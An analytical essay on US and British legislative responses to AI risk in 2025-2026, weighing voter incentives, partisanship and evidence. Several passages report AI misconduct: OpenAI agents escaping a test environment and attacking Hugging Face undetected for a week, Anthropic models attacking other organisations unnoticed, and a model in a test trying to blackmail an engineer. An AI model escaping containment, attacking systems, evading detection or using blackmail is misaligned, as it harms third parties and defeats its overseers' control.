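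When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.1 points from the same increase.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error on the first figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. These are averages, and additional projects might have prevented less damage per dollar. Still, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

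Suppose a president has $27,000 to spend. Spending it on relief would gain him one vote, while spending it on preparedness would prevent about $200,000 of damage before long but gain him no votes. A president who understands this and wants his party to win may still choose relief without making a reasoning error.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, gained no more votes than preparedness did, so voters may simply like receiving money. If so, a politician would still probably win few votes by preventing an AI disaster, since prevention doesn't involve paying voters.

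Voters' attitudes may also be less fixed than these results suggest. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), people oppose spending on preparedness mainly because they don't know its advantages over relief, rather than because they have never experienced a disaster. If the same is true of AI, explaining what prevention would achieve might build more support for it than a frightening incident would.

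The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate how much voters want preparedness. If so, some politicians neglect it because they misjudge their own incentives, which is itself a reasoning error. But voters may say they care about preparedness without rewarding it at elections, and Healy and Malhotra measured actual votes.

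### What legislators said before the attack

Members of Congress were worried about AI escaping control well before any dramatic incident. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the June 2025 hearing, reports that the Republican Neal Dunn asked about a test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer. When Clark said that safety testing could reduce such problems, Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran, correctly explained that nobody writes each rule a modern AI system follows, and he warned that AI would soon do its own research.

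But the hearing was mostly about beating China, and some of it was less careful. The Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a film clip to illustrate a rogue AI army. He also said he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to obey the law. Either a vivid story or a sensible concern could lead someone to propose such a bill, so the proposal alone doesn't show which persuaded him.

On 16 April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he didn't trust Congress to set sensible limits in time. Eric Burlison, a Republican, marvelled at an automated factory and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies,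 as we would expect from a politician who answers to local voters.

Some of this anxiety followed Anthropic's recent announcement that it would give only selected customers access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at breaking into computers. Legislators who worried about Mythos were responding to new evidence, although a company also gains when people believe its product is powerful.

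The witnesses didn't all share Crane's fear. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know more about how the models work. A reasonable person who is uncertain about the danger should recommend something close to this. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued that America might lose its lead if Congress did not act on national security, so concern about China doesn't always count against legislation.

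### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no internet access got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the agents spent about a week outside the test environment before OpenAI noticed, and that by then someone had already reported the attack to the FBI. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked other organisations three times and that it had failed to detect the attacks for months.

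Suppose a legislator had thought there was a 20% chance that AI companies couldn't reliably contain their best agents. If an escape like this was five times as likely if they couldn't as if they could, she should raise her estimate to about 56%. A colleague who had already put the chance at 90% should raise it only to about 98%. Neither should raise their estimate of the chance of human extinction nearly as much, because much more would have to go wrong after an escape.

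On 10 August, 19 House members asked the Speaker to hold immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote that the attacks might be "the canary in the coal mine" and asked what had caused them and what rules would prevent more. These were good questions, because the attacks were real failures of the kind that matter for loss of control, and the members asked for information before choosing a remedy.

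Politics could also explain the letter. All 19 signers were Democrats, the Speaker was a Republican, and the midterm elections were less than three months away. They also used the letter to warn that AI would destroy millions of jobs, though the attacks were not evidence of this.

One signatory's record suggests that the attacks changed what some members were worried about. In April, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari had raised concerns about the use of AI in the war with Iran, and about AI's energy use and effects on the climate. By August she had signed a letter calling for hearings on escaped models. This is weak evidence, because it compares one news summary with one letter that she didn't write.

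Partisanship can't explain everything, because Republicans also wanted answers. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions about the attack in September. Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless". Nine months before the attack, he had already said in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) that "the status quo is not acceptable" and that AI companies did whatever they wanted.

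### A resignation and a stalled bill

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said the people building AI believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warnings had made some legislators pay attention. Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader John Thune were working on a bill, which Cruz said would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

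If a resignation moved Congress more than an actual attack did, Congress would seem to have been responding to a vivid story. Coxon told legislators little about AI researchers' beliefs that surveys hadn't already shown. But he gave up his job over the danger, which makes him more believable than someone who ticks a box in a survey. Congress had also been away for much of the summer, so legislators who wanted to respond to the July attack had little chance to pass anything before September. That may partly explain the timing.

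Coxon's resignation almost certainly didn't start the bill. LaCasse, citing Gold's sources, writes that it largely motivated the senators. But Gold describes a bill already in progress, and companies and campaign groups were commenting on the text within two days of Coxon's announcement. Two other proposals came before the resignation. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. It would require independent audits and let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Democrat Greg Casar and the independent senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposed ban on superintelligent AI the week before Coxon resigned.

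Cruz's support could have come from greater worry about the danger, a wish to override state AI laws, or both. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft, which was probably the same bill, would also override state AI laws, as Cruz had tried to do in 2025. He may have accepted some safety rules to get the override.

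OpenAI also lobbied for a national law. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". This counts against the view that Congress failed to act simply because companies opposed regulation. But a company can ask for regulation and still prefer one moderate national law to many stricter state laws, so lobbying may have affected the bill's contents more than whether it passed.

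The momentum was brief. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. "Panic" is a poor description of Hawley, at least, given what he had said a year earlier. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election had almost gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), adding that this frustrated him.

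We would see a rise and fall like this if a frightening story had faded from legislators' minds, or if they had stayed just as worried but couldn't agree on a complicated law in the few weeks before they left to campaign. If the story had faded, the senators should have had little to say about AI in October and November, but they still had plenty to say.

The day the talks stalled, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Cruz objected. We can't infer much about the Senate from one objection. Cruz may have thought the bill would slow American companies, wanted to protect his own negotiations, or preferred not to give a Democrat a victory five weeks before an election. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum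 in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) lists only Democrats as the bill's sponsors.

The election clearly affected what happened next. On 30 September Senate Democrats blocked a Republican bill about the effect of data centres on electricity prices, although the House had passed it by 417 votes to 3. They said its protections were optional. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* quotes the Democrat Martin Heinrich calling the bill "nothing more than a messaging bill on the eve of an election". Republicans said the vote put Democrats on record. We can learn little from either party's behaviour about how well it judges risk.

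### Trump and the voluntary accord

By mid-September President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI and said that the only one it needed was a strong, smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, so someone who opposes binding rules can sign it without contradiction, and Trump may not have changed his mind.

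A president might choose this kind of agreement because he thought that slowing down would hand the lead to China, or because he wanted to reassure voters before an election without upsetting the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC poll that month found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. One test of the president's sincerity would be whether anyone checked the audits after the election, and what the government did when a company failed one.

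His administration's record on chips is a better test of the China argument. Powerful AI needs specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers. Some of those buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

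It is hard to believe both that China must not win the AI race and that American companies should sell it hundreds of thousands of chips. Defenders of the sales could reply that China would otherwise build its own chip industry, and that it is better for Chinese companies to depend on American technology. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of that model to China. Even so, successful lobbying seems to explain the approvals better than a firm belief that a Chinese lead would be disastrous does.

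That evidence concerns the administration, not Cruz or other legislators who make the same argument. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. But they did so after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, when restrictions were popular, so their support is only modest evidence of what they believed before.

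### Britain

British ministers faced no general election in 2026, so a campaign is a less likely explanation for their slowness. Their stated reasons for it have also changed. A House of Lords Library briefing from before the 2026 incidents notes a report that ministers had delayed a short AI bill in June 2025 to prepare a more comprehensive one. That December, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas instead of "a big all-encompassing bill". She had taken over the department in between, so the shift may only reflect the change of minister.

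Uncertainty explains Britain's record better than it explains America's. According to the briefing, experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems will be able to undermine human control, and this makes policy difficult. Successive governments paid for evidence while they waited, setting up an institute to test AI models and commissioning a study of how to respond if people lose control of one. But a government can also use research to put off a decision. Ministers could show that they aren't doing this by saying in advance which test results would lead them to legislate.

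Some British politicians and officials were worried about AI long before the attack on Hugging Face. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, while warning against hype. By December 2025, over 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign. Ahmed put the number at more than 125 at the end of July 2026, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Both figures are rounded, so we can't say exactly how many joined in between, but roughly three quarters or more of the supporters had signed before the attack and can't have been reacting to it.

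Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, complained that she had to scroll a long way through her news to find any mention of the attack. If other legislators had the same experience, the attack was less vivid to them than its later fame suggests.

In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, which he compared to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill, and that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Sobel may sincerely want the ban, but introducing such a bill requires little of a politician and does not commit the government to anything. The bill is therefore weaker evidence of Parliament's view of the danger than a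 government bill would be.

A minister could reject Sobel's bill without misjudging the danger. Berger herself said that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models. If the most dangerous systems come from abroad, a British ban would do little unless other countries copied it. The bill would also require the government to seek an international agreement, and that may matter more than the ban.

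### After the midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question didn't separate the two, and many voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The poll therefore doesn't show whether voters want legislators to prevent human extinction. It is also weak evidence that voters now reward politicians who promise to prevent harm, which would be the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found.

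Congress did make progress on electricity. On 19 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres, according to The News International's *US Senate passes bipartisan permitting bill to speed energy and grid projects* (2026). The contrast with AI safety is probably due in part to legislators acting on costs that voters can see and neglecting dangers that they can't. But the permitting bill took four years. By that standard, the failure to pass an AI safety law within four months of the attack on Hugging Face is fairly ordinary, and explaining it doesn't require a special theory of how people think about AI.

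Democrats soon disagreed about who should be in charge of AI policy. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a new committee on AI and called the time until the presidential election a "two-year audition", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar plan to protect their own authority. Cruz, whose committee would also lose influence, said that Hickenlooper's idea "makes no sense". People can have good reasons to prefer existing committees, but beliefs about AI alone probably don't explain why views matched committee positions so closely.

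Another possible explanation is how Congress works. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that earlier bipartisan AI bills failed partly because the Senate held its main discussions in private in 2023, so the public never understood why the bills were needed. Open hearings may well help, but the public hearing in June 2025 didn't lead to a law either.

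Some interest continued after September. More than two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety. One of its leaders was Moran, who had asked in June 2025 about AI doing its own research. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a national emergency. But AP found no clear consensus on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

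### Records that could decide between the explanations

For a few individuals, the public record rules out some explanations. An attack in July 2026 did not start Moran's and Hawley's worries about AI, since both had spoken about them at least nine months earlier. For most legislators, we have only a vote, a signature or a sentence in a news report, and each fits several explanations.

The weeks after an election allow a partial test of incentives, because members who are retiring or have lost their seats no longer need to please voters. If fear of voters had held back an AI safety bill, these members should have become more willing to support one in November and December. Researchers could compare them with colleagues who will run again, after accounting for party. The comparison would have to use the bills members sponsored and what they said, because leaders decide what comes to a vote,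 and Democrats had a good reason to wait until January, when they could pass a stronger bill.

Dated drafts would also help show whether policymakers were responding to evidence or to a vivid event. If a senator's staff were already writing rules for escaped agents in May 2026, the attack in July can't have given them the idea. If they added the rules in August and kept them after the news coverage ended, they were probably responding to evidence. If they copied the rules from a readily available bill and dropped them in October, they were more likely reacting to the event, though they might also have given up the rules in negotiations.

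The most useful record would be legislators' private estimates of the danger from before and after the attack. A researcher could compare these with the legislators' votes, and check whether a dry technical report changed the estimates as much as a dramatic resignation that conveyed the same information. It isn't clear that anyone collected such estimates before July 2026. Asking now would mean relying on legislators' memories of what they believed, and after a surprise people often think they had expected it.
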